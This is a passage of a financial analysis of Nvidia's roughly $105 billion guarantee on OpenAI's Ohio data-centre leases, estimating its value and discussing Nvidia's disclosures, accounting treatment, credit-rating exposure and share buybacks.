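Another way to estimate the value of Nvidia's guarantee is to use the 2.75 percentage points that Broadcom's guarantee appeared to save Anthropic on its debt. If Nvidia charged that rate on $105 billion, its fee would be about $2.9 billion in the first year. If its exposure then fell like the balance of a mortgage, 20 years of fees would be worth about $22 billion when the buildings opened, using a 7% discount rate. For the guarantee to bring in that much gross profit, about 15% to 20% of the first generation's sales would have to depend on it.

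That estimate could be too high, because Anthropic's unguaranteed debt also would be repaid after the rest and because Nvidia's guarantee may end early. It could be too low if lenders now consider OpenAI riskier than Anthropic was. Unlike the simple break-even, though, a market price includes the extra that investors charge for losses likely to come in a slump.

The break-even calculation leaves out several other things:

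- Later generations of equipment. Nvidia could sell two or three more sets at the site over 20 years, which would make the deal look better. If OpenAI defaulted early, another tenant would have to buy them.
- Timing. Any default might come years after Nvidia had been paid for the first set, which also favors the deal.
- Operating costs and tax, which would reduce the profit that Nvidia kept. Tax relief might also reduce the cost of a loss.
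- The value of keeping rivals out of the buildings, apart from any sales already counted.
- The effect on Nvidia's other customers. If chips for Ohio delayed their orders, some of them might turn to a rival.

Later sales could easily outweigh everything else on this list. If Nvidia sold three generations of equipment for the site at similar prices and 10% of each depended on the guarantee, the gross profit would be $34 billion to $45 billion before discounting. For all those sales to happen, OpenAI would have to survive well into the 2030s or another tenant would have to replace it.

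### What Nvidia discloses

The guarantee was not on Nvidia's July balance sheet because the quarter ended three weeks before the signing. Nvidia described it in the note on commitments and contingencies, where it put the "maximum gross exposure" for all its guarantees at $108.5 billion. That figure does not subtract anything SB Energy might recover from the buildings. Hudson Labs, a financial research company, classified the guarantees as off-balance-sheet obligations and called the scale of the Ohio deal unprecedented.

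US accounting rules generally require a guarantor to record the fair value of its promise as a liability at the outset, even if it doesn't expect to pay. Since each Ohio guarantee generally takes effect when the lease on that building begins, Nvidia might not record most of the liability until 2028 or later. That liability would be much smaller than the cap. The Anthropic comparison suggests about $22 billion for all nine buildings, but Nvidia's own estimate could be very different.

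Nvidia hasn't said whether it will treat the Ohio guarantees as derivatives, as it does its guarantees for AI cloud companies. If it did, it would report changes in their fair value each quarter. A fall in OpenAI's creditworthiness could then reduce Nvidia's reported profit long before any default.

In the risk factors of its August quarterly report, Nvidia warned that SB Energy might not find a replacement tenant or buyer on acceptable terms, that Nvidia itself might have to take on long leases, and that it might not recover its money from OpenAI "promptly or in full". It also warned that it might be unable to reduce its other commitments if demand changed. But it listed these risks separately and didn't discuss how a single OpenAI failure could cause several of them. It gave no estimate of the probability of default or the expected loss.

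### How credit analysts and shareholders see the risk

S&P's downgrade of Oracle in July 2026 shows that a rating agency may penalize a company for depending on OpenAI. Nvidia is in a much stronger financial position. If an agency counted the guarantee's entire cap as debt, Nvidia's debt would rise from $33.4 billion to about $138 billion. That is only five or six months of operating income at the October quarter's rate. As of early December 2026, there were no public reports of an agency downgrading Nvidia over the guarantee.

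Nvidia borrowed on good terms in June, shortly before the deal. The ten-year notes it sold pay 4.95% interest, compared with 5.75% on the Anthropic debt that Broadcom guaranteed. Those terms can't reflect what bond investors think of the Ohio guarantee, because the press reported the plan a month after the sale.

Shareholders objected most clearly to July's larger plan, but the debate has continued since the signing. In November, Kress explained the conditions on the guarantees and promised that Nvidia would stay selective about future financing, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Being selective would limit how many weak customers Nvidia supports, but it would do little to reduce the existing exposure in Ohio, where one tenant accounts for 89% of all Nvidia's guarantees.

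Nvidia's directors do not seem to think the company needs to save up for a default. In September, a month after the signing, they authorized another $150 billion of share buybacks. At the end of October, Nvidia could still spend $227.3 billion on buybacks, more than twice the guarantee cap. It doesn't have to do so, and most of the Ohio exposure is years away. But money it spends on buybacks before 2030 won't be available if OpenAI defaults, so Nvidia would have to rely more on its profits and borrowing at the time.
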